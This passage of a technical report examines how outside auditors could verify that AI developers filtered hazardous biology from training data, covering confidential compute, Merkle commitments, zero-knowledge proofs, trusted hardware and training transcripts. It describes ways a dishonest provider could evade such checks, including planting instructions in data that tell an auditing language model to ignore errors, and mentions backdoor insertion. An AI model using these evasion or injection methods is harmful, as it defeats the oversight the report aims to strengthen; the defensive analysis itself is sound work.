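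### Running the auditor's code on hidden data

The auditor can also write a program, send it to the provider and receive only the results. Statistical agencies have long worked this way. Opoku and Banahene describe a US Census Bureau service in which researchers develop their programs on artificial survey records. Staff then run the programs on the confidential data and review the output before releasing it.

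EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested whether an outside evaluator could look for dangerous knowledge in a training corpus without being able to read it, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. EleutherAI acted as the provider and hosted more than 200,000 documents from a public web corpus (Falcon-RefinedWeb), a public set of instructions and answers (OpenOrca), and a private collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with a lot of text about the chosen biological agents.

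Using PySyft, OpenMined's open-source library, the evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data that had the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The evaluator then submitted the code to EleutherAI, which, as the data owner, could reject it, ask for changes or approve it. After the program ran on the real documents, EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

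The program searched for three fairly harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones: *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium; respiratory syncytial virus (RSV); and influenza. It used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks a document highly if a search term appears many times in it but in few other documents.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the corpus returned |
|---|---|---|---|
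| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. The search flagged roughly 60 documents in total, but the percentages in the table would add up to about 140, so the searches for the two viruses may have returned many of the same documents.

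The recall figures are based on very few documents. For RSV, 0.03% of 200,000 is about 60 documents. At a precision of 0.11, about seven of them were relevant, which implies about 11 relevant documents in the whole corpus. With so few cases, the search's recall on similar documents could plausibly range from about 30% to 85%.

EleutherAI could calculate recall only because it already knew which documents were dangerous. In a real audit nobody would know, and EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure their method's accuracy before running it remotely. That measurement is useful only if the test documents resemble the hidden ones. A provider could instead plant the auditor's labelled documents in the corpus, which would recreate the conditions of EleutherAI's demonstration.

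The project's goal was only to find out whether the corpus contained the agents. A search with 60% recall can easily do that, since one confirmed document is enough. But such a search is a poor way to show that a filter worked, because if it found nothing, the auditor would not know whether the corpus was clean or the search had missed something.

EleutherAI left verifying the results to future work. The evaluator had no proof that the program ran as written or on the promised data. A dishonest provider could run it on a cleaned copy of the data, or edit the summary while reviewing it. Because the provider reads the code before running it, it could also delete the documents that match the search terms and keep others on the same subject.

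OpenMined has since dealt with part of this problem for a different kind of test. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation of a Gemini model. Outside evaluators ran confidential prompts on the model inside isolated hardware without seeing its weights, and Google never saw the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Nobody examined training data, but the same arrangement might let an auditor search a corpus without revealing the search terms. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the American government's AI testing centre agreed in March 2026 to do research with OpenMined on evaluations that use confidential data.

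Privacy protections can make small counts useless. The British government's case study *OpenMined* describes how four outside researchers used PySyft to query records of user activity at LinkedIn and DailyMotion. The software added random noise to every answer so that it would reveal almost nothing about any individual (differential privacy), and the data owner limited the total information released. If the noise typically shifts a count by 10, it hardly affects a count of 21,000 matching documents in the whole corpus. But it would hide the difference between zero and three prohibited documents in a sample, which matters a great deal at these rates.

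### A language model as the reader

A search program can count words, but it cannot reliably judge whether a passage would help someone culture a pathogen. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as a trusted intermediary. Both sides agree on the model, the prompt and the permitted answers. The model then reads the private data, returns one of those answers and keeps no memory of the data.

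Cryptographic methods for computing on hidden data offer mathematically proven guarantees, but they are far too slow for this job. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the time to run a language model under such methods at hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, one-word verdicts on 58,000 documents would take more than four months, even if reading the documents took no time. A model in isolated hardware is much faster, but its guarantees are heuristic, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove that a model will interpret a vaguely worded rule correctly.

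Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, developed the idea into a working prototype for audits. The data owner first sends the auditing model a hash of every file, so the owner can't change a file during the audit without detection. The outside party then asks questions, and the model searches the files and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct a document.

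Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published codebases, treating the code as secret and asking the prototype, for example, whether the code implemented the system described in the accompanying paper. Given a randomly chosen wrong paper, the prototype answered "no" every time. Given the right papers, it gave five unexpected answers to the questions about whether the code and results matched the paper, and these seemed correct on inspection.

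The model was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of good quality. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron gives the share as under 20%, which is right only if the answers about the paper are also counted. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases and did not check every verdict by hand. An auditor trying to measure a residual rate of 0.005% would need a far more consistent model, or people to recheck what it flagged.

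The tests used a simulation of the isolated hardware, and the model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, so Google could have seen the private files. Rowstron expected this problem to disappear once large models could run in isolation, and the August 2026 evaluation suggests that this is now possible for at least some proprietary models.

The most serious problem Rowstron identifies is that the owner can plant instructions in the data, such as a comment telling the model to ignore errors. The prototype cannot keep such instructions out because the model has to read the files. Its defence is a signed record of everything the model read, which could expose them later. But the owner keeps that record private unless someone compels its release, so an auditor would first need a reason to be suspicious.

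Such attacks are easier when the model is public because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, an attacker can test instructions on a private copy until one works. Keeping the model secret makes it harder for the two sides to verify that the right one ran.

A filter audit could limit the damage from planted instructions by showing the model one document at a time and clearing its memory after each. An instruction could then change the verdict only on the document that contained it, so a provider would have to plant one in every prohibited document it wanted to keep. The machine could add up the verdicts and release only the total, a number between 0 and 58,000 that carries less than 16 bits of information.

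An auditor who asks for examples of missed documents also risks exposing private text in the model's answers. Duddu and He address this by training the model not to repeat sensitive passages. A separate monitor also checks each answer and rewrites any that paraphrase private text. An audit that releases only a count doesn't need these protections.

Even a model that cannot be corrupted may share the filter's errors. Llama 3.3 70B was used to help build the Deep Ignorance filter, so an auditor who used it to check the documents the filter kept would probably repeat some of the filter's mistakes. A model from another developer would be a better choice, and the auditor should test it on planted documents, as with human readers.

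### Why an audit sample wears out

Labelling a large sample is expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse it when the provider updates its filter. This is safe only if the provider has learned nothing about the labels. Suppose 8 of 4,000 sampled documents are prohibited, so the auditor estimates that a corpus of 410 million contains about 820,000. The provider finds out which eight they are and deletes them. When the auditor checks the same sample again, it contains no prohibited documents, and the auditor reports an upper bound of 307,000 even though about 820,000 remain in the corpus.

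Keeping the eight labels secret is not enough, because a provider can work them out from its scores. Opoku and Banahene demonstrate this for audits of artificial data that statistical offices release in place of confidential records. Their attacker knows which records are in the sample but not their labels. The attacker repeatedly gives every record a random plus or minus sign and asks for the resulting average. Each answer is an equation in the unknown labels, and a computer with enough equations can solve for all the labels. In simulations with 200 to 800 records, the attack recovered every label once the number of exact answers reached about 60% of the number of records. Opoku and Banahene recommend no longer using a sample of n records after about n/2 such answers.

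When prohibited documents are rare, a provider needs far fewer exact scores to find them. It could submit a version of the filter that removes half the sample, see how many prohibited documents remain, and keep halving until it had isolated one. That takes at most 12 steps in a sample of 4,000, so the provider could find all eight prohibited documents with fewer than 100 exact scores.

The safest remedy is to draw and label a new sample for each audit. If that costs too much, the auditor can limit the number of answers and make each one less precise, for example by reporting only a pass or fail instead of an exact score. Opoku and Banahene found that light rounding did little to stop their attack, while heavier rounding or enough random noise almost always prevented a full reconstruction.

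Repeated attempts help the provider even when each one uses a new sample. Under China's manual check, a corpus with 4.5% prohibited items has about a 7% chance of passing. The method described in the standard sets no limit on attempts, and a provider that made ten would have about an even chance of passing at least once. An auditor who expects up to ten attempts can allow a 0.5% risk of error in each instead of 5%. The upper bound from a clean sample then rises from about 3/n to 5.3/n, so the auditor needs a sample about 77% larger for the same guarantee.

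Opoku and Banahene also recommend setting the questions, the acceptable error and the schedule before anyone opens the sample, and including a control that should fail. For a filter, the natural control is a sample of the unfiltered corpus. If the control also passes, as it often could under China's manual check, a pass for the filtered corpus is no evidence that the filter removed anything.

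## Proving that the filter was run on the corpus

An auditor can only sample the corpus that the provider presents. If the provider filtered half its data and offers only that half for inspection, the residual rate will look very low. To test the execution claim, the auditor has to establish that the provider ran the agreed filter on every document and acted on every decision. This check can be mostly automated because nobody has to judge whether a document is dangerous, but it is difficult to let an outsider verify the result without reading the documents.

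### Fixing the corpus and the filter in advance

The provider first commits to its data, usually by publishing a cryptographic hash of each document. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, so the provider cannot later substitute another document. Much of a corpus comes from public web pages, though, so a publisher could check whether its article was included by hashing it and looking for a match. To prevent this, the provider adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it.

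The provider can combine the 410 million hashes in a Merkle tree and publish a single hash instead. It hashes each salted document, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so 410 million documents take 29 rounds. The final hash, called the root, is typically 32 bytes long and changes if anyone alters a single letter in the corpus. To prove that a document is in the tree, the provider supplies the document's salted hash and one neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. The 29 neighbouring hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

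The full protocol has five steps:

1. The provider publishes the Merkle root of the raw corpus.
2. It publishes a commitment to the filter, including the word list, the classifier's weights, the threshold and the code that splits documents into chunks.
3. It runs the filter and records a decision for each document.
4. It publishes the Merkle root of the filtered corpus, in which each entry carries its position number from the raw corpus. The numbers must increase, so the provider cannot enter a document twice.
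5. It proves that each entry matches the raw document at that position and that the filter keeps it. It also proves that the filter removes every document missing from the filtered corpus.

The proofs about removed documents would prevent a provider from changing a model's behaviour by selectively removing acceptable documents after the first commitment. An auditor worried only about dangerous text could skip these proofs.

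The protocol cannot show that the committed raw corpus is everything the provider holds. The provider could still train the model on text that was never in the first tree, so a later proof has to connect the filtered corpus to the model's weights.

### Checking a random selection

The auditor does not have to check all 410 million decisions. Suppose the provider mishandled a share d of the documents, by keeping some that the filter would remove or removing some that it would keep. If the auditor challenges m documents at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled document is

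1 − (1 − d)ᵐ

If the provider mishandled 0.1% of the corpus, or 410,000 documents, 3,000 challenges will expose this with about 95% probability. Rarer violations need proportionally more challenges. For the same probability, the auditor needs about 30,000 challenges if 41,000 documents were mishandled, and about three million if 410 were.

Skipping the filter on part of the corpus can be hard to detect because most unfiltered documents would have passed anyway. Suppose the filter removes 1% of documents but fails to run on 300 of 5,000 equally sized files. Then 6% of the corpus is unfiltered, but only 0.06% of all documents were kept when they should have been removed. The auditor has an 83% chance of finding at least one of them with 3,000 challenges, and needs about 5,000 for a 95% chance.

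The provider must make its commitments before it learns which documents the auditor will choose. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose this order for checking whole training runs in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The auditor signs the provider's finished record of commitments before anyone reveals the random seed that determines the challenges. Their scheme is only a design so far, but they list filters on the content of training data among the claims it could eventually verify.

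The random seed that selects the 3,000 documents for a spot-check should come from the auditor. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Merkle root can serve as a source of random bits, and suggests using it to set the order of training examples. If the root also selected the documents for the spot-check, a provider with a 5% chance of escaping detection could change one salt, recompute about 30 hashes and see which documents the new root selects. It would need about 20 attempts on average to find a favourable selection. To make repeated attempts impractical, the auditor would have to check about 55,000 documents, which would push the chance of escape below 1 in 2⁸⁰ per attempt.

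An unanswered challenge should count as a failure. Otherwise, the provider could blame a damaged disk whenever the auditor picked an awkward document. The simplest answer is to hand over the document and its salt so that the auditor can run the filter. This exposes only 3,000 documents out of 410 million, but some of them may be private or illegal.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider answer a challenge without handing over the document. The auditor sees a public statement, such as "the document at position 81,204,117 of the committed corpus passes the committed filter". The provider proves the statement using the document, its salt and its path through the tree, all of which stay private.

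*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that audits need from such proofs. Completeness means that an honest provider can always convince the auditor. Soundness means that a provider without valid evidence has only a negligible probability of convincing the auditor. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

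The provider builds the proof by turning the filter's computation into equations between whole numbers. The Deep Ignorance classifier removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. Multiplying scores by 10,000 turns the threshold into 105. Suppose a document has two chunks, with scaled scores a and b. The provider chooses a number m and proves that (m − a)(m − b) = 0, so m equals one of the scores. It then proves that neither m − a nor m − b is negative, so m is the larger score. Finally, it proves that 105 − m lies between 0 and 105, so the filter keeps the document. The auditor learns that these statements are true without learning a, b or m.

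The arithmetic in these systems wraps around to zero at a large prime number. *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), uses the prime 2,130,706,433. If a document's highest score were 300, 105 − 300 would wrap around to 2,130,706,238, which is far outside the allowed range. But wrapping can also make a false equation look true, so Solberg had to set limits on every intermediate value in the model.

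The proof needs an exact function, so the provider has to specify details that a written description can leave vague, such as how many listed terms a document must contain to be sent to the classifier.

Classifiers also normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between machines, so the provider has to convert the classifier to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the whole-number version of the language model Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A converted filter would probably decide differently from the original on some documents near the threshold. The provider should therefore use the converted version as its actual filter, and the auditor should measure that version's error rates.

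The soundness of a good proof system is far stronger than a 95% spot-check. Solberg puts the error at 2⁻¹⁰³ for each round of the proof, which is roughly the chance that any one attempt to cheat succeeds. Across 34.5 million proofs, or about 2²⁵, the chance that at least one false proof gets through on its first attempt is about 2⁻⁷⁸. An auditor who checks 3,000 proofs should therefore worry far more about the documents outside the selection than about a false proof within it.

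### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, a working system of this kind. The provider commits to its dataset and proves, one batch at a time, that training on it produced the committed model weights. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights. The provider computes the function privately and publishes the result with a proof.

Of the audits by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the copyright audit is the closest to a filter. It runs a small neural network on each image in a training set and proves that the image's numerical features differ from those of a copyright holder's work. They tried this on 1,020 photographs of flowers, at an estimated cost of $108, or about 10 cents per image. At the cloud price they used, that pays for nearly five minutes of computing per image. An audit of the demographic make-up of the same data would cost as much.

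They also audited a film recommendation system. One test used random samples to check whether the system had ranked a film lower than it should. Estimating the film's rank to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how the recommendations would change if the inputs changed, which required training the model twice and proving both runs.

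These prices are low largely because the models were tiny. The recommendation model had about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the image models had a few million. Even so, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Converting the image models to whole-number arithmetic reduced their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

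Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name two main limitations of ZkAudit. It reveals the model's architecture, which matters little for a filter whose design the auditor already knows. It also does not protect against tampering with the data before the provider commits to it. They add that a complete audit would need further proofs that the input data is genuine and that the provider prepared it correctly. For a web corpus, that preparation includes extracting text from pages, and a faulty extractor could lose words that the filter looks for.

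### Faster proofs since 2024

One advantage of a filter audit over the full ZkAudit protocol is that it only has to prove that a finished classifier ran. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proofs of training substantially harder because training is long and often random, and each step depends on everything before it.

Proofs that a finished model was run have improved quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs for a standard set of models, including BERT, an older relative of the Deep Ignorance classifier. The proofs ran on one server, though it had 4 terabytes of memory. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve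 handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token, and processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. Producing the proof takes 72–94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters processed 4,096 tokens, 41–50 times as long as the computation itself. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a provider could not use it unchanged on a confidential corpus. FlashProve would also need some adaptation, because its proofs hide the model's weights and a filter audit mainly has to hide the text.

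*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes rules about data in the proof. The provider commits to a manifest that lists the sources, licences and preprocessing of its data, along with quotas on how much of each kind training may use in each pass. The proof shows that training drew its batches from the committed data and stayed within the quotas. Setting the quota for one kind of data to zero would amount to filtering it out.

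In tests with texts of 2,048 tokens, each training step took 16.8–31.2 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take roughly two to four days. Akgül and colleagues found no quota violations, as expected, since the proof enforces the quotas. However, the system covers only the fine-tuning of a small set of weights added to a public model, so it gives no information about that model's original pre-training data. The proof also does not check the manifest's labels, so if a provider labels a virology protocol as cookery, it counts towards the cookery quota.

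### What it would cost to prove the Deep Ignorance filter

Deep Ignorance used a word list to send about 34.5 million documents to ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with roughly 400 million parameters. If these documents average 2,000 tokens, the classifier processes 69 billion tokens. The table gives rough estimates of what it would take to prove every classifier decision. It also covers a spot-check of 3,000 random documents, which would require proving far fewer decisions because only about 253 of the documents would reach the classifier.

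| Basis of the estimate | All 34.5 million documents, on one machine | Cost | 253 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve's speed, adjusted for model size | 180 days | $11,000 | 2 minutes |
| Smallest model in *zkLLMPoT* | 67 years | $1.5 million | 4 hours |
| ZkAudit's price per image | 324 years | $3.7 million | 21 hours |

The first two estimates assume that GPUs cost about $2.50 an hour, the price implied by Solberg's figures. The first is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a model with a fortieth of the active parameters takes a fortieth of the time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving language-model training, found that proofs for small models are much less efficient. Its largest model had 104 times as many parameters as its smallest but took only 8.3 times as long to prove, 130.6 seconds against 15.7 for a text of 512 tokens. The ZkAudit figure is too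 low because its image network was perhaps a hundredth the size of ModernBERT. All three estimates extrapolate from different kinds of model, so a full proof could cost anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to many millions.

The word-list search has to cover all 410 million documents, but it is much simpler than running a neural network. If documents average 5,000 characters, a program that looks up each character in a table would need about two trillion lookups. Solberg's proof for a single text of 16,384 tokens involved 700 billion lookups and took under seven minutes. The proof also has to recompute each document's hash to tie the text to the commitment. At Solberg's hashing speed, the core of the hashing would take about a day on one GPU.

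Checking millions of separate proofs could be harder than producing them. FlashProve's proofs for its much larger model are 18.78 megabytes each, and checking one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. If each document had its own proof of this kind, the auditor would receive about 650 terabytes of proofs for a corpus of about two terabytes and would need more than 18 years to check them. The provider would have to merge them into a few short proofs. Akgül and colleagues do this for fine-tuning, where the final proof is 4–6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

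A spot-check avoids most of these problems. Even on the slowest estimate, a provider could prove the 253 classifier decisions within a day, and the auditor could check them one by one. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing 410,000 mishandled documents can therefore get a cryptographic check with little computation. Detecting a few hundred mishandled documents would take millions of challenges, and the computation would begin to approach that of a full proof.

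### Running the filter in isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment can run the whole filter with far less computing overhead. The hardware keeps the program and its data in memory designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing them. When the program starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application, and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares these hashes with those of the agreed software and checks the signature, usually through a service run by the chip's maker or a cloud company.

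For a filter audit, the isolated program would read the documents and check them against the Merkle root of the raw corpus. It would then run the filter and publish the root of the filtered corpus, with a count of the documents kept and removed. Because each document can be filtered separately, the provider could divide 5,000 files among many machines. The auditor would add up the signed counts and notice if 300 files were missing.

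Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that NVIDIA's isolated GPUs run less than 5% slower than normal. Running the Deep Ignorance classifier in isolation would therefore take about 0.26% of the computation used to train the model, compared with 0.25% without isolation. A full proof at FlashProve's overhead would take 18–24% of that computation.

Trask and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot in which OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used such hardware to test a model. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's confidential one, and five rows from a public dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. As in EleutherAI's trial, researchers wrote the code using mock data, but here both organisations had to approve it before it ran. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning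 the results took only 71 seconds, and most of the remaining time was spent agreeing on what to run.

The pilot was mainly a test of procedure. OpenMined later acknowledged that it had not protected either side's real secrets. The Gemini evaluation in 2026 did protect them. Trask and colleagues also warn that in large clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information. A filter should be less exposed to this than a large model, because the machines running it hardly need to communicate.

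The auditor still has to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier generations of such hardware by observing side effects such as timing, and have caused errors by disturbing the chips. A provider that keeps the machine in its own building has physical access and plenty of time to attack it, so a data centre run by someone else would be safer. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests in this hardware, accepts that auditors still depend on the hardware's makers. Adding suppliers does not necessarily help. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes how Apple extended its private cloud service to Google's data centres in June 2026, using components from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. This gave the service more independent sources of attestation, but users also had to trust more companies' chips and software.

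Attestation also identifies a program without establishing what it does. An auditor may confirm that the right file ran but overlook a line of code that exempts certain websites. In *PICACHV*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in data analysis with a monitor that checks each operation against a data-use policy, such as a rule that patients' records may leave only in groups of at least 20. They used proof-checking software to verify that the monitor's rules enforce such policies correctly, and attestation then shows that the monitor is running. A provider might use the same approach to show that no document reaches the filtered corpus without a decision to keep it. The guarantee assumes that the hardware is completely secure and would not cover whether the classifier's decisions are sensible.

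Documents can also change between stages. A provider might extract text on one machine, remove duplicates on another and filter on a third. *Sharing is caring* (2026) points out that existing tools usually monitor only their own machine. The auditor should therefore check that the Merkle root each stage publishes is the one the next stage reads.

A provider that cannot use isolated hardware can at least sign its records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that list the dataset's version and hash, the code and the software environment, and link them to the exact model file that users download. This would help an auditor find a careless provider's mistakes, such as training on last month's version of the corpus. A dishonest provider could still sign a false statement, but the signature would make it harder to deny having made the statement.

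An auditor could reasonably combine the two main methods by running the whole filter in isolated hardware and asking for zero-knowledge proofs on 3,000 random documents. This spot-check could still catch a provider that broke into the hardware, so the provider could hide only a fairly small number of documents with any confidence of escaping detection.

### Certificates that fail on new documents

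Proofs that certify a model's quality can mislead even when the cryptography works perfectly. For example, a provider might keep its classifier secret and prove in zero knowledge that it is 99% accurate on the auditor's test documents. Luck and colleagues studied such certificates for accuracy, fairness and privacy, and showed that a provider who knows the test data in advance can prepare a model that passes the audit but performs badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. Standard statistical tests did not detect any problem with the training data.

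Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Of the six, three had no protection, and three did not fully describe their procedure but suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable. Every proof in a vulnerable audit can still be valid, because each one correctly shows how the committed model performs on the chosen data.

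To fix this, the provider must commit to its model before it sees the test, and the auditor must then use fresh data that is independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions has the certified property on data from the same source, within a small margin of error. A gap as large as the one in their experiment would be easy to find, because a model with 30% accuracy has about one chance in 600 million of getting at least 19 of 20 fresh examples right. The test would still miss a hidden exception for a few marked documents.

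The best source of fresh examples for testing a filter is the committed corpus itself. The provider knows every document in it but not which ones the auditor will draw, so it can prepare for the test only by making the classifier work well on nearly the whole corpus, as the accuracy claim requires. Someone still has to label the drawn documents, either at the provider or in isolated hardware. The resulting certificate applies only to that corpus, so each new crawl needs a new commitment and a new sample.

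## Proving that the model was trained on the filtered corpus

A provider can prove that it perfectly filtered a corpus and still train its model on the unfiltered copy, or on the filtered corpus plus virology papers. An auditor therefore also needs evidence that the provider trained the final model on the committed corpus and no other data.

### Training transcripts

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem Proof-of-Training-Data and proposed a partial solution. The provider keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals). The auditor then tests whether the transcript could be a true account of how the final weights were produced.

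Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor can instead re-run a few segments, each covering the training between two consecutive checkpoints. Small hardware differences will keep the new weights from matching the reported ones exactly, so the auditor accepts a segment if the two sets are close enough. A dishonest provider might fabricate other segments and hope that the auditor doesn't pick them. Choi and colleagues therefore added two checks that need less compute and cover the whole run.

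One check fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data in advance, both of which are normally random. If the provider could choose these freely, it could invent a false transcript that starts from weights close to the finished model, or arrange innocent-looking data so that training leads to that model. Choi and colleagues require the provider to derive both from a seed, which it computes by hashing together the hashes of all the training documents and a short number of its choice. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and therefore the whole run, so it is very hard to train on one dataset and later find another that would explain the same checkpoints.

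The other check uses the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. Let L(d, W) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights W predicts document d. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − L(d, W)

The auditor calculates how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next. If the transcript is true, the rise should be largest for documents from the segment between those checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Testing 1% of the documents was enough to see it, and they estimate that these checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters they tested, but faded towards the end of training in a model with 70 million.

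The auditor can use the same measurements to estimate the largest share of the listed data that the provider could have skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen documents show a rise below some threshold. If the provider had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of its documents would also fall below that threshold. If only 3% do, the provider probably skipped at most 30% of the segment. This matters for a filter audit because a provider could replace listed documents with undisclosed ones without changing the total amount of training.

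### What a transcript can miss

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false transcript with GPT-2.

| False transcript | Sign that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined together as one | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | No rise in memorisation for the listed data |
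| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | Too many listed documents that looked unseen |
| 50% more data of the same kind added to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights |
| 5% more data of a different kind (computer code) added to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights |

Unreported additions to the training data matter most for a filter audit and are the hardest to detect. The auditor can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about, and the memorisation test failed to detect the extra data even when the segment contained 50% more than reported. Only the size of the weight change was suspicious, and the auditor would have to re-run the segment to confirm the addition.

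Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested, 5%, was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 12,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each. They did not measure the smallest addition their method could detect, but they say it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They also say it cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The 250 malicious documents that Anthropic's researchers needed for a backdoor would total about 0.5 million tokens at the same length, a fiftieth of the smallest addition tested.

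A provider could hide more data in a larger training run. A run on a trillion tokens with 100 checkpoints has segments of 10 billion tokens, and 5% of one segment is 500 million tokens. That is enough for all 24,453 papers on hazardous biology in the WMDP collection, even if they averaged 20,000 tokens each. Saving checkpoints more often would help, but a provider might also hide an addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

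A provider could spread its additions across many segments so that no segment stands out. Re-running random segments works fairly well against this. If half the segments contain substantial additions, five random re-runs have about a 97% chance of including at least one such segment. If only one segment in 100 contains them, the chance is 5%.

Re-running segments of training would be much more sensitive if training were exactly repeatable, because even one undisclosed document should then normally produce different weights. The auditor would still detect the document only if it re-ran a segment that included it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6–8.2%.

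The auditor also needs access to the data, weights and code, which the provider usually wants to keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that the provider could hand over only hashes and supply the full files on a secure cluster during the check, but they leave confidentiality to future work. An accepted transcript is good statistical evidence that the model trained on most of the listed data. But the auditor has to assume that the provider hasn't found a forgery that evades the check, because Choi and colleagues tested known attacks and did not prove that the method stops every attack.

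### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data and weights secret and provide a much stronger guarantee. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, give a clear definition of what such a proof establishes. The provider publishes commitments to a dataset D and a model M, then proves that

M = Train(D)

where Train is a fully specified training procedure. If the statement is true, the procedure took no training data other than D. An auditor could check that D is the filtered corpus by comparing its commitment with the one from the filtering stage.

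ZKBoost proves this for boosted decision trees, which are common in fraud detection and credit scoring. It checks the finished trees without repeating their construction. Proofs for 100 trees took 19–53 minutes on a fast network, depending on the dataset. Proofs for neural networks usually have to follow the training step by step, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out. They propose a way to avoid this, but the systems with published figures for larger networks prove individual training steps.

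Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, survey such systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves steps in fine-tuning language models. *zkLLMPoT* gives figures for Kaizen, a 2024 system for image networks, and *zkDL* (2023) describes a faster system for networks of similar size.

| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
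| zkDL | Eight-layer network with just over 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | Language models with 3–13 billion parameters, training only a small add-on | 122–249 seconds |

These times are not directly comparable because the systems use different networks, batches and hardware. The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters, but VeriLoRA leaves nearly all of them unchanged. For training that updates the whole network, published proofs seem to cover only models with up to tens of millions of parameters, which is very small for a language model.

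Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. On the 13-billion-parameter model with inputs of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 327 seconds and 45 gigabytes of GPU memory. Checking proofs took 14–31% as long as producing them, so the auditor would also need a lot of computing time. At that ratio of 1,000, proving a $1 million pre-training run would cost about $1 billion, and probably more, because pre-training updates every weight.

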